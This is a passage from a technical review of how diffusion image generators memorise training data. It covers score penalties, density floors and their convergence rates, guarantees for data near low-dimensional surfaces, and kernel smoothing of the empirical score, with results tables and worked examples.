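Few researchers have tested penalties of this kind on images, and two tests from autumn 2026 both use a different penalty from the one above. In *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) observe that a sampler cannot reproduce its training examples unless the score diverges, and conclude that a network without very large scores cannot memorise. This is right for exact copies, but the one-point example shows that a bounded score can still produce blurred copies.

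Kim and colleagues tested their penalty on a generator of celebrity faces trained on the CelebA-HQ dataset. To provoke copying, they fine-tuned it for 50,000 steps, alternating 100 passes through a fixed set of 100 faces with one pass through 5,000 faces from the full dataset. They penalised x + s(x, t) instead of the score s(x, t) alone. In the variance preserving process, this sum determines the sample's velocity, and it is zero when the data are standard Gaussian. The penalty therefore pulls the score towards −x instead of towards zero.

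The penalty replaces the ordinary loss whenever the squared size of x + s exceeds a fraction γ of the value that a single memorised training example would produce. Kim and colleagues counted copies at both a strict and a loose threshold of LPIPS, a distance between images computed from the features of a trained network.

| Model | Copies, LPIPS ≤ 0.1 | Copies, LPIPS ≤ 0.3 | FID (lower is better) |
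|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.00% | 0.08% | 14.93 |
| No penalty | 28.53% | 33.11% | 24.33 |
| Penalty on x + s, γ = 0.7 | 3.50% | 20.65% | 15.88 |
| Penalty on x + s, γ = 0.5 | 0.05% | 15.31% | 14.38 |
| Penalty on x + s, γ = 0.3 | 0.00% | 3.80% | 15.87 |
| Penalty on s alone, γ = 0.7 | 1.46% | 15.75% | 25.74 |
| Penalty on s alone, γ = 0.5 | 0.29% | 2.31% | 156.08 |
| Penalty on s alone, γ = 0.3 | 0.02% | 0.23% | 295.58 |

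With the penalty on x + s and γ = 0.5, almost no samples are copies under the strict test, and the FID is as good as before fine-tuning. But 15 per cent still count as copies under the loose test, so they are close to a training face even though most fall outside the strict threshold. At γ = 0.3 most of these near-copies disappear too, and the FID is slightly worse. This is better evidence of novelty than the experiments in the plane provide.

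Penalising the score alone ruined the images at the lower values of γ. This is probably because a score near zero makes the sample grow when the variance preserving process is reversed, while a score near −x leaves its size unchanged. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what is penalised, though, because the penalty on x + s had a coefficient 100 times as large.

The limit that Kim and colleagues use also rises roughly like 1/σ² as the noise falls, so it sets no fixed bound on the score. This may suit images better. Near zero noise, the squared size of the score is about d/σ² around an isolated training point, but about (d − D)/σ² if the data fill a surface of dimension D. A limit between these two values would let the score bring a sample back to the surface without pulling it all the way to one training image.

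Kim and colleagues also applied the penalty to Stable Diffusion v1.4. Without it, 78 of 200 generated images had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to a training image, and with it none did. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only from 0.302 to 0.299. Zero out of 200 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, penalise how sharply the network's output changes with its input. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the network can magnify a small change in the noisy image. A Tikhonov penalty does not limit this factor. For training points at +1 and −1, the slope of the penalised score midway between them is (1/σ² − 1)/(σ² + c). This slope grows without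 bound as the noise level σ approaches zero, because the weights the score gives the two points switch more and more abruptly from one to the other.

Jaziri and colleagues found that, in a network trained on 4,096 celebrity faces, one singular value of the Jacobian dominated the others at intermediate noise levels, and increasingly so as copying rose during training. Their penalty, GeoReg-DM, is the square of this largest singular value. The full Jacobian takes too much computation to form at every training step, so they estimate the value from a few combinations of its rows, and only for the examples in each batch whose loss is most sensitive to the input. They report that the penalty suppresses copying.

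*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) also identifies intermediate noise levels as the most effective place to intervene. A Tikhonov penalty has most of its effect later in the run, at noise variances below c. On CIFAR-10, a sample is guaranteed to stay in its cell once σ falls to about 0.17. For the penalty to have much effect before then, c would have to be at least 0.03, which would leave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 in the finished image.

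## Density floors and guarantees as the data grow

Unlike the Tikhonov penalty, the density floor has a rule for how its strength should shrink as the training set grows. Statisticians have also proved how fast the resulting score approaches the true one. These proofs concern fidelity, and whether they also rule out copying depends on the error measure used.

### A floor under the density

The score ∇ log p is the gradient of the density divided by the density, ∇p/p. Where data are sparse, p is close to zero, so a small error in estimating it can change the ratio enormously. Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, therefore keep the denominator from falling below a density floor ε:

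ŝ(x) = ∇p̂_h(x) / max(p̂_h(x), ε)

Here p̂_h is the density of the training set after adding Gaussian noise of variance h. Where p̂_h is above the floor ε, ŝ is the empirical score at that noise level. Elsewhere, ŝ is the empirical score multiplied by p̂_h/ε, a factor that goes to zero far from the data.

Their first result concerns the score of the data distribution with no noise added. The variance h is then the bandwidth of the estimate and can be chosen freely. They assume that the distribution's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, with a parameter α for their width, and that the true score differs between any two points by at most L times the distance between them.

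The error is the squared difference from the true score, averaged over the true distribution. Without this weighting, the error over all of space could be infinite even for two distributions that are impossible to tell apart from N samples. This would happen with two Gaussians whose means differ by 2^(−N), because their scores differ by the same tiny amount everywhere.

### Three sources of error

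The error has three parts, given here without constants and logarithms.

| Source | Size |
|---|---|
| Sampling: N training points stand in for the whole distribution | 1/(N h^(1+d/2)) |
| Floor: the score is too small where the density is below ε | ε/h |
| Smoothing: added noise changes the score being estimated | h |

The sampling error takes the most work to bound. Wibisono and colleagues first measure the difference between the smoothed training set and the smoothed true distribution by squared Hellinger distance, which they bound by about 1/(N h^(d/2)). A theorem from empirical Bayes statistics then bounds the squared difference between the two floored scores by about 1/h times that distance. This step needs the floor, but the bound depends on ε only through its logarithm.

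The floor can therefore be tiny. With ε = N⁻², the floor error is negligible and h is the only choice left. A smaller h reduces the smoothing error but increases the sampling error. The two are equal when 1/(N h^(1+d/2)) = h, which gives

h = N^(−2/(d+4))

The total error is of the same order, N^(−2/(d+4)). For 20 points in the plane, these rules give h ≈ 0.37 and ε = 0.0025.

Wibisono and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They construct many densities that are too similar to tell apart from N samples, but whose scores still differ. Any estimator, including a neural network, must then do badly on at least one of them.

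Halving the error in d dimensions takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as much data. That is 8 times as much in 2 dimensions, 128 times in 10, and about 10⁴⁶³ times in 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Only stronger assumptions about the data can reduce these figures.

### From the score to samples

To generate samples, Wibisono and colleagues apply the floor to the density of the noised training set at every noise level. They measure sample quality by total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event between two distributions. In d dimensions, the amount of data their guarantee requires grows as 1/error^(d+4), so halving the error requires 64 times as much data in 2 dimensions and 16,384 times as much in 10.

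The guarantee holds only if the ratio of the noise variance to the squared signal, σ²/m², is at least about α² ln N / N^(2/d) at the last score evaluation. For Gaussian data, this threshold is roughly ln N times the level at which Biroli and colleagues found that a sampler collapses onto a single training point, so the guaranteed part of the run ends before the collapse.

The ratio must also be at most 1/(4L − 1). For a standard Gaussian, where α and L are both 1, the two limits are compatible only if N^(2/d) is at least 3 ln N. If the unstated constant in the lower limit is one, this requires five points in two dimensions and about a billion in 10 dimensions.

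Wibisono and colleagues expect the error introduced by the floor to let the model generalise. But a floor of N⁻² is too low to do this. Near an isolated training point, the noised density is at least

exp(−r²/2σ²) / (N (2πσ²)^(d/2))

where r is the distance to that point. With 20 points in the plane and σ = 0.1, this exceeds the floor of 0.0025 out to a distance of 3.4σ. About 99.7 per cent of noised copies of the training point are closer than that, so they follow the ordinary empirical score. As σ falls, the unaffected region becomes even wider relative to σ. If the sampler continued to zero noise, nearly all of these samples would end on the training point. What prevents copying here is the stop at a positive noise level.

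Dou, Kotekal and colleagues (2024), in *From optimal score matching to optimal sampling*, call such early stopping "quite ad hoc and unprincipled", because authors can choose the stopping level to make the proof work. They show that it isn't necessary for data on the interval from −1 to 1 if the density is at least a known constant throughout that interval. Their density floor varies with position, and at each x it equals the lowest value that the true noised density could have under this assumption.

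At low noise, the estimators use the smoothness of the density instead of relying on the empirical score. If the density has smoothness 2 (roughly, two derivatives), they switch at a noise variance of about N^(−2/5), and below that level the squared error of the score stays near N^(−2/5) instead of growing without bound. The sampler can then run to zero noise and still achieve the best possible rate in total variation. This is an alternative to early stopping, but the proof covers only one dimension.

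### A floor on the weights

Baptista and colleagues tested a density floor on their 20 points in the plane, using the variance exploding process. They put the floor under the unnormalised sum of weights instead of under the density itself:

s(x, t) = −(1/σ²) · Σₙ kₙ(x − xₙ) / max(Σₙ kₙ, c), with kₙ = exp(−|x − xₙ|²/2σ²)

The density is this sum divided by N(2πσ²)^(d/2), so a constant c is equivalent to a density floor of c/(N(2πσ²)^(d/2)), which rises as the noise falls. For c = 0.01 and 20 points in the plane, the floor is 0.00008 at σ = 1, 0.008 at σ = 0.1 and 0.8 at σ = 0.01. It exceeds N⁻² when σ is below about 0.18, so at low noise the experiment tests a much stronger regulariser than the one in the theorem.

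Baptista and colleagues plotted 100 samples for each of c = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found that the samples collapsed onto the training points less as c increased. They measured the memorised fraction with the distance test they had used for the Tikhonov penalty, but did not measure fidelity.

A single training point in the plane shows what the floor does to each sample. With s = −ln σ as the time variable, the distance r to the training point follows

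dr/ds = −r · min(1, exp(−r²/2σ²)/c)

If r/σ is below √(2 ln(1/c)), the minimum is 1 and r shrinks in proportion to σ, so r/σ stays constant and the sample ends exactly on the training point. If r/σ is above this threshold, r shrinks more slowly than σ. The ratio then grows, which weakens the pull further, and the sample stops before it reaches the training point. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 2.15. Starting from σ = 1, a sample at a distance of 2 becomes an exact copy, while one at a distance of 3 stops at about 2.97.

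If the starting point is drawn from a Gaussian in the plane, the probability that r/σ is below the limit is exactly 1 − c, so the floor produces 99 per cent copies at c = 0.01, 90 per cent at c = 0.1 and none at c = 1. Even at c = 1, a sample that starts very close to the training point still ends near it. The floor leaves most samples as exact copies and the rest away from the training point, whereas a Tikhonov penalty blurs every sample a little.

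With 20 training points, the same reasoning applies once a sample is close to one point and far from the others. At c = 1, the floor begins to act in the dense centre of the data at a noise variance of about 0.05. Samples start to settle on individual points at roughly the same variance, so the floor effectively stops the sampler at this collapse.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models*, give a statistical reason for a floor that rises as the noise falls. They set the score to zero wherever the estimated density is below 1/(Nσ^d), because too few training points lie nearby to estimate the gradient reliably. If the density estimate is the Gaussian mixture, this threshold corresponds to c = 2π, or about 6.3, in the plane. One training point adds at most 1 to the sum of weights, so the score around an isolated point is set to zero.

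For a density with smoothness 2, Zhang and colleagues stop the sampler early, at a noise variance of N^(−2/(d+4)), and obtain a total variation error of the same order, which is the best possible apart from logarithms. Unlike earlier proofs of this kind, theirs does not require the density to be bounded away from zero wherever data could occur, a requirement that excludes data in well-separated clusters.

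### The same floor in high dimension

A value of c that works in two dimensions does not work for images. In d dimensions, a noised copy of a training point lies at a distance of about σ√d from it, so its unnormalised weight is about e^(−d/2). As d grows, this weight shrinks, and so does the share of samples that one training point captures.

| Dimension | Copies at c = 0.01 | Copies at c = 0.1 |
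|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 49% | 8% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.01% |

Copying decreases here because the samples that are not copies have stalled, so the decrease isn't an improvement. For a CIFAR-10 image, the typical weight is about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷, so a floor of c = 0.01 would multiply the score by about 10⁻⁶⁶⁵, and the sampler would output its starting noise almost unchanged.

Choosing c near 10⁻⁶⁶⁷ would not solve the problem either. In high dimension, nearly all noised copies are at almost the same distance from their training point, relative to σ, so nearly every sample becomes a copy if the exponent of c is slightly too low, and nearly every sample stalls if it is slightly too high.

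The constant floor N⁻² also fails at this size. With 50,000 images, the density at a typical noised training image is below N⁻² when the noise variance is above about 0.06, and above it at lower noise. The floor would therefore remove almost all of the score early in generation, when the empirical score is most accurate, and leave it unchanged late in generation, when the empirical score leads to copies of training images. N⁻² is meant for a fixed dimension d and a growing N, and Wibisono and colleagues' proof that the floor error is small requires N to be at least exponential in d.

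### Blurred copies with a small score error

Li and colleagues object to judging a diffusion model by the error of its score. The usual guarantee bounds the total variation distance between a sampler's output and the slightly noised true distribution by roughly the average score error plus a term that vanishes for long runs. With enough data, the empirical score also has a small error, so a model can satisfy the guarantee even though every sample is a blurred training example.

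They bound the number of training points N that the empirical score needs for a small error if sampling stops at a small time δ, when the noise variance is about 2δ. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the bound is proportional to d/(2δ)^((d+4)/2). For data confined to a ball, it grows exponentially with d/δ. In a two-dimensional experiment, the measured error of the empirical score fell in proportion to 1/N, as the theory predicts. When they ran the sampler to δ = 0.01, samples generated with the empirical score clustered around the training points, while those generated with the true score did not.

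A small total variation error does limit visible copying, although the objection is correct about where the samples come from. Total variation distance bounds the difference in the probability of any event, including falling within a given distance of a training example, passing the ratio test or passing the SSCD similarity test. If the distance from the noised true distribution is 0.05, the memorised fraction can be at most 5 percentage points higher than for fresh data with the same small amount of noise. The clustering in the two-dimensional experiment therefore shows that the total variation error there was not small.

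The sample sizes explain how a model can have a small score error and still generate blurred training points. In the plane with δ = 0.01, the factor 1/(2δ)³ alone is 125,000. The blur has a standard deviation of 0.14, and with that many training points from a standard Gaussian, more than a thousand lie within that distance of the centre. A blurred training point there is usually closer to many other training points than to its own source, so no test could identify it as a copy. With 20 training points, the same blur leaves obvious clusters. Li and colleagues' blurred CIFAR-10 images show what the exact solution produces, but the score error is not small at that sample size, because the bound for such data grows exponentially with the dimension.

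Consistency in total variation therefore implies that visible copying disappears as N tends to infinity, but it guarantees little at any particular N. The bound allows every sample to be a copy until it falls below one, which in high dimension takes more data than anyone has. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes most of this theory as applying when N grows while the dimension is fixed or effectively low, and as assuming that training makes the true score error small.

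### Guarantees that a training set can satisfy

Total variation is too strict for data on a low-dimensional surface. The true distribution has no probability off the surface, so even a tiny amount of leftover noise gives the maximum distance of one. Researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so that small displacements count as small errors.

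However, the training set is itself a consistent estimate by this measure. Its error falls like N^(−1/D) for data on a surface of dimension D greater than 2, so a guarantee at this rate doesn't distinguish a good sampler from one that returns training examples.

Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, prove essentially this rate for suitably chosen diffusion networks. Their result covers very general data, assuming only a suitable measure of intrinsic dimension and a limit on how heavy the tails are. The data need not have a smooth density or lie exactly on a surface. They present the rate as matching the sharp rates known for training sets. This is a strong result for fidelity, but it provides no evidence of novelty.

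Their experiment has the same limitation, because it did not test whether the models copied training images. They used an image generator with 128 input numbers and fixed all but 10 or 100 of these at zero to create datasets of known dimension. They trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of the images. The models for the 10-dimensional data had consistently lower FID, as the theory predicts.

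A convergence rate faster than N^(−1/D) would be evidence of novelty, because any distribution confined to N points is at least about that far from the true one. *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution* (2023) uses a related criterion for generators other than diffusion models. It proves that the learned distribution stays far from every distribution confined to the training examples, provided the generator has a smooth inverse.

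### Faster rates near a surface

Some diffusion results improve on the N^(−1/D) rate. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Tang and Yang that score matching reaches rates that depend only on the surface's dimension, without first estimating the surface. If the surface is smooth enough, the rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. However, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces*, point out that such proofs rely on a specific network structure that must be configured for the training data, which may be impractical.

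Lyu and colleagues instead use the empirical score itself and change only the end of the run. The sampler stops at a noise variance of about N^(−2/(D+4)) and then jumps to

Σₙ wₙ(x, t) xₙ

This is the weighted average of training points that already appears in the empirical score. Stopping alone would leave noise in every direction, including off the surface. Because all the training points lie on the surface, the average removes most of the noise off the surface while keeping the variation along it. In the paper's illustration with 70 training points on a circle, the stopped samples form a fuzzy ring, and the jump moves them close to the circle, including into the gaps between training points.

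The averages are new points because the stopping level is above the noise variance of about N^(−2/D) at which a sampler collapses onto single training points. At the stopping level, roughly N^(4/(D+4)) training points still share the weight, or about 21 for N = 2,048 and D = 6. When the data lie on a curved surface, the average falls slightly inside it, by an amount of the same order as the noise variance.

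For data with a smooth density on a smooth surface of dimension D, Lyu and colleagues prove that a sampler trained on N points has a Wasserstein error of about N^(−2/(D+4)), regardless of the number of pixels. When D is at least 5, this error shrinks faster than that of the training set itself. They tested the result on random rotations of four-dimensional space, which form a surface of dimension 6, embedded in 50 dimensions. Between 256 and 16,384 training points, the errors of the sampler and the training set closely followed the predicted slopes of −0.2 and −0.167. With 2,048 points, increasing the surrounding dimension from 16 to 512 hardly changed either error.

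The next table shows how much more data it takes to halve the error under each guarantee. The dimension is that of the whole space in the first three rows and of the surface in the last two.

| Result | Measure of error | Dimension 6 | Dimension 10 | Dimension 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floored score, Wibisono and colleagues | Squared score error | 32 | 128 | 4,096 |
| Floored sampler, Wibisono and colleagues | Total variation | 1,024 | 16,384 | 17 million |
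| Thresholded score, Zhang and colleagues (smoothness 2) | Total variation | 32 | 128 | 4,096 |
| The training set itself | Wasserstein | 64 | 1,024 | 1 million |
| Final averaging step, Lyu and colleagues | Wasserstein | 32 | 128 | 4,096 |

Lyu and colleagues' result is the best evidence here that one procedure can achieve both novelty and fidelity, but they did not test it on images. For 50,000 images on a surface of dimension 20 and size about one, the rule gives a stopping variance of about 0.4. The images that share the weight would then be far apart, and their pixel average would probably look like a multiple exposure.

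Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, aim for coverage instead of consistency. A sampler covers the surface at a given scale if it gives every patch of that size at least a fixed fraction of the patch's true probability. A training set of N examples leaves gaps of size N^(−1/D). They prove that a sampler with a coarse score can come very close to a distribution that covers patches of size N^(−β/(4D)), where β measures how smooth the surface is. When β is above 4, these patches are smaller than the gaps.

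The proof combines two problems. The easy one is at a fixed, moderate noise level, where the noised training set approaches the noised true distribution at a rate of about 1/N in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so little data is needed to get the broad shape right. The moderately hard one is at lower noise, where the score only has to move samples back to the surface, and a smooth surface is easier to learn than the density on it. However, the guarantee allows the proportions to be wrong by a constant factor, so a model could meet it while generating twice as many pandas as it should.

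### The cost of using every training example

Both the density floor and the final averaging step compute the empirical score directly, so each sampling step requires a sum over the whole training set. Baptista and colleagues warn that this may take a prohibitive amount of computation for large datasets. For CIFAR-10, one step compares the noisy image with about 150 million stored pixel values. The computation grows in proportion to the training set size N, and the guarantees require N to grow exponentially with the dimension. The training set must also stay available for as long as the sampler is in use.

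Lyu and colleagues suggest training a network to approximate the empirical score and applying their final step to the network's output. The network could then fit the empirical score closely without producing copies, because the sampler never uses it below the stopping level. Using a network avoids computing the empirical score's sum over the training points, but the proof covers only the exact empirical score, so the network's error would need a separate bound.

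Learning the true score down to low noise is harder, because the training loss favours the empirical score. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, for data in well-separated clusters, the true score's training loss at low noise exceeds the minimum by at least an amount proportional to d/σ², unless N is exponential in d. Further training of a sufficiently flexible network therefore tends to move it away from the true score, even when the training set is large by ordinary standards.

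## Smoothing the empirical score over nearby points

A density floor and a Tikhonov penalty both shrink the empirical score. Smoothing instead changes where it points. At each noisy point x, the sampler adds small random shifts ξ, evaluates the empirical score at each shifted point, and averages the results. For the variance exploding process this gives

s̃(x, t) = −(1/σ²(t)) · (x − E x̄(x + ξ, t))

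where x̄ is the weighted average of training points from the empirical score and E is the average over the shifts. The shifts are usually Gaussian with mean zero and variance h in every coordinate. If h is zero, this is the empirical score.

Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, built a sampler that computes this formula directly from the training set, without a network or any training. They wanted to imitate the unintended smoothing that networks introduce because they tend to learn smooth functions first.

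### Averages of groups of training points

At low noise, x̄ is the training point nearest to x. A shifted copy of x can land in a neighbouring Voronoi cell, where a different training point is nearest. If the sampler uses M shifts, each shifted copy has its own nearest training point, and the smoothed score points towards the average (barycentre) of these M points.

At higher noise, the score points towards a weighted average over all possible groups C of M training points, with repeats allowed. Leaving out a term that depends on the random shifts, Scarvelis and colleagues show that the weight of a group is proportional to

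exp(−M (|x − c̄|² + Var(C)) / 2σ²)

where c̄ is the group's barycentre and Var(C) is the mean squared distance of its members from c̄. Groups that are close to x and tightly clustered therefore get the most weight. As the number of sampling steps grows, the samples converge to barycentres of this kind.

In an example with two training points, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the two shifts are 0.5 to the right and 0.5 to the left. If the sample's horizontal coordinate is between −0.5 and 0.5, its two shifted copies are closest to different training points, and the sample moves to the midpoint. Further out, both copies are closest to the same training point, and the sample reproduces that point. With three training points and two shifts, the possible end points are the training points and the midpoints of the sides of the triangle they form.

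Averaging over all Gaussian shifts gives a smoother result. At low noise, a sample with horizontal coordinate u moves towards a point with horizontal coordinate 2Φ(u/√h) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the shifts have standard deviation √h = 0.5, a sample at (0.1, 0.3) moves towards (0.16, 0) instead of (1, 0), where it would head without smoothing. As σ falls by a factor of ten, the sample's height above the axis shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03 with or without smoothing. Its horizontal coordinate moves from 0.1 to only about 0.35 with smoothing, compared with 0.91 without. The smoothed sample ends up on the line between the two training points without copying either.

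Smoothing produces varied samples only if sampling stops early, because it slows the motion towards a few fixed end points without preventing it. If the run continued to zero noise, the sample would end at about (0.94, 0), close to a copy. With shifts of standard deviation above 0.8, every sample would end at the midpoint.

### Averaging log-densities

Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why a smoothed sample still approaches the data at full speed. The score is the gradient of the log-density, and the average of a gradient is the gradient of the average, provided the shifts have the same distribution everywhere. Smoothing the score is therefore the same as smoothing the log-density. A sampler that takes enough corrective steps at its final noise level then draws from a density proportional to

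exp(E log p̂(x + ξ))

where p̂ is the density of the noised training set. This is a geometric average of p̂ over nearby points. A kernel density estimate takes an ordinary average instead, which puts probability wherever a shift can carry it. A geometric average stays near zero if even a modest share of the shifted points have a density near zero.

A single Gaussian shows the difference. Suppose the noised data have variance v in the direction off the surface. Smoothing the density adds the variances, giving v + h. Smoothing the log-density gives

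E[−(x + ξ)²/2v] = −x²/2v − h/2v

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the variance stays at v. With v = 0.0001 and h = 0.01, smoothing the density raises the standard deviation off the surface from 0.01 to 0.1, while smoothing the log-density doesn't change it.

The same argument works for any data on a flat surface. The squared distance from x to a training point splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part is the same for every training point. Averaging the perpendicular part over the shifts adds only a constant to the log-density. Shifts in all directions therefore have the same effect on the score as shifts along the surface alone.

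Along the surface, smoothing does change the density. If training points lie on a line at spacing Δ and the sampler stops at σ = 0.1Δ, the unsmoothed density at a training point is about 134,000 times the density midway between two neighbours. With shifts of standard deviation Δ/2, it is only about 8 per cent higher. So the shifts have to be about half the gap between neighbouring training points to even out the density.

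Smoothing therefore weakens the pull towards single training points but not the pull towards the surface, whereas a Tikhonov penalty weakens both equally.

### Where averages fail

On a curved surface, an average of training points is a plausible new sample only if the points are close together compared with the radius of curvature. The midpoint of two points 10 degrees apart on a unit circle is at radius 0.996, almost on the circle, but if the points are 90 degrees apart, it is at radius 0.71.

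For a densely sampled unit circle at low noise, the smoothed score has its resting place at these radii:

| Standard deviation of the shifts | Radius where samples settle |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.65 | 0 (the centre) |

The ring shrinks slowly, then collapses to a point once the standard deviation passes about 0.63. Yao and Paulin (2026), in *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing*, plotted the smoothed density for these four widths and found the same progression from memorisation to collapse. Farghly and colleagues measured how well smoothed models fit 1,000 new points on a circle. As smoothing increased, the error fell to a minimum and then rose.

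More smoothing can also change which shape the samples follow. When Farghly and colleagues trained on points from a wavy circle, light smoothing kept the waves, stronger smoothing produced a plain circle, and still stronger smoothing produced a single point. With sparse data, all three are possible interpretations of the training set, and the width of the shifts determines which one the samples follow.

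Their theorem for curved surfaces bounds the difference between smoothing in all directions and smoothing only along the surface. It requires enough data, low enough noise, and shifts that change the distance to the surface by less than 1/96 of the surface's reach, a measure of how gently it curves (for a sphere, the radius). In d dimensions, Gaussian shifts typically change that distance by √((d − D)h), where D is the surface's dimension. For a 20-dimensional surface among CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, this is 55√h, so √h would have to be below about 1/5,300 of the reach. Smoothing would then fill the gaps between training images only if neighbouring images were within about 1/2,700 of the reach of each other. Photographs are almost certainly much further apart, so although the theorem explains the mechanism, we can infer little from it about images.

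The image experiments support this. Farghly and colleagues first worked with handwritten fours compressed to 32 numbers each, using 100 training examples. As smoothing increased, the samples changed from exact copies to new fours, whereas samples from a kernel density estimate soon stopped looking like digits. They then used 16 training pictures to generate 64 × 64 pictures of a bright spot moving round a circle, working directly in pixel space. On these pictures, ordinary Gaussian shifts did only slightly better than the kernel density estimate. Shifts along the true surface worked much better, but that surface is unknown for photographs.

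### Smoothing as a larger training set

Gabriel, Ged and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-Smoothed Scores for Denoising Diffusion*, treat the empirical score as the true score plus sampling noise and ask how much of that noise smoothing removes. For data on a flat surface of dimension D, the variance of x̄ around its true value is proportional to 1/(Nσ^(D−2)) at low noise. Errors at two points become nearly independent once the points are more than a few σ apart. An average over shifts of variance h therefore combines roughly (h/σ²)^(D/2) independent errors, which reduces the variance to about

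σ² / (N h^(D/2))

Smoothing also blurs the true score, which introduces a bias. The squared bias is of order h², so the total error is smallest when h is about (σ²/N)^(2/(D+4)). The best shifts shrink as the training set grows, but much more slowly than σ falls.

Gabriel and colleagues conclude from these bounds that smoothing has the same effect as enlarging the training set from N to about N(h/σ²)^(D/2), but this formula exaggerates the gain. They tested it on 100 points from a four-dimensional Gaussian. At σ² = 0.01 the best h was 0.3, for which the formula predicts a 900-fold larger training set, but the unsmoothed score needed at most about seven times as many training points to reach the same Kullback–Leibler divergence. In ten dimensions it needed about twenty times as many at the same noise level. The formula compares two upper bounds and leaves out the bias, and 100 points are too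 few for its approximations at such low noise. Matching a training set seven times as large without extra data is still a substantial gain.

Gabriel and colleagues also show that, with enough training points nearby, x̄ averaged over the shifts is approximately x̄ computed at the higher noise variance σ² + h. Smoothing therefore flattens the weights and leaves the denominator at σ², while the Tikhonov penalty raises the denominator and leaves the weights sharp. Lyu and colleagues' final jump to a broad average of training points also relies on flat weights. The approximation is poor for isolated points. In the two-point example, it gives an average of 0.38 instead of 0.16.

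The divergence measures fidelity, so Gabriel and colleagues tested for copies separately. They trained on 100 points from a spiral, with an average gap of about 0.75. At h = 0.75, where the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.87, the smoothed sampler filled in much of the spiral. Much smaller shifts gave copies, and much larger ones put samples off the spiral. They also applied the ratio test to handwritten digits, using 100 samples for each of several values of h. As h rose, the samples became more distinct from the training digits but also noisier, and at h = 1.8 they looked like combinations of training digits. So in pixel space, the samples lost fidelity for much of the novelty they gained.

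Some evidence suggests that trained networks smooth in a similar way. Gabriel and colleagues trained a network on two points and found that its output closely resembled the empirical solution averaged over shifts of standard deviation 0.15. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows theoretically that regularised two-layer networks tend to learn approximately a smoothed empirical score when the training points are evenly spaced on a line. Neither result covers the large convolutional or attention-based networks that generate images.

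### Gaussians shaped to the data

Instead of averaging over shifts, a designer can replace each training point by a Gaussian that is wide along the surface and narrow across it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein proximal operators describe score-based generative models and resolve memorization*, arrive at such a model through optimisation theory. A proximal operator takes one step that lowers an objective but charges for the distance moved. In their version the thing that moves is a probability distribution ρ, which starts at ρ₀, and the step minimises

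β² H(ρ, π) + W₂²(ρ₀, ρ) / 2T

Here π is the data distribution, β sets the noise level, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. H is the cross-entropy, which is small when ρ puts its probability where π is dense. With an added noise term, the solution of this problem is exactly the reverse process of a diffusion model. The equations for the optimum also give the score at every noise level once the density at zero noise is known.

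They therefore model only the density at zero noise, as a sum of Gaussians centred on training points zₙ, each with its own learned matrix Γ(zₙ) that sets its width in every direction. Adding noise to a sum of Gaussians gives another sum of Gaussians, so the other noise levels need no further training. They fit the matrices by minimising the average of |s|² + 2∇·s over the training data, a form of score matching that works without added noise.

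At a centre, this loss keeps falling as the Gaussian shrinks, which would bring back memorisation. Training points that are not centres counteract this, because a Gaussian that is too narrow gives them a very large score. In their experiments, they used only a subset of the training data as centres. They report that the model learns the score from less data than a standard network and generalises, though their examples are illustrative and not on the scale of an image generator.

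### Image generation without training a score network

Scarvelis and colleagues first tested their sampler on 500 points from a checkerboard pattern. Moderate smoothing brought the samples closer to the true distribution than the training points were, but strong smoothing put samples in the squares that should be empty. They also reduced computation by summing over only the 15 nearest training points and 15 random others, 6 per cent of the training set. This made almost no difference to the samples.

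On 128 × 128 photographs of butterflies, the smoothed sampler had a better kernel inception distance (KID) than a diffusion network trained for a little over five hours on a data-centre GPU (0.011 against 0.022). KID is a relative of FID, and lower is also better. The sampler took 0.41 seconds per image on a laptop processor, while the network took 1.20 seconds on the GPU. The sampler's images had softer details, as expected from averaging. Butterflies are a favourable case because the photographs line up, so wings are averaged with wings. KID doesn't penalise copies either, so the comparison doesn't measure novelty.

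For faces, which don't line up, Scarvelis and colleagues ran the sampler on the compressed vectors of an autoencoder, a network that encodes each image as a short vector and decodes it. They discarded any sample identical to a training vector. This gave a KID of 0.092, against 0.108 for a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator. They acknowledge that the best diffusion networks produce higher-quality images.

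Yao and Paulin's method, MM-SOLD, corrects the shrinkage that averaging causes. It generates a large batch of samples together. At each step, it moves every sample along the smoothed score at a small fixed noise level, adds random noise, and then adjusts the batch so that its mean and covariance match those of the noised training set. The batch must contain more samples than there are dimensions.

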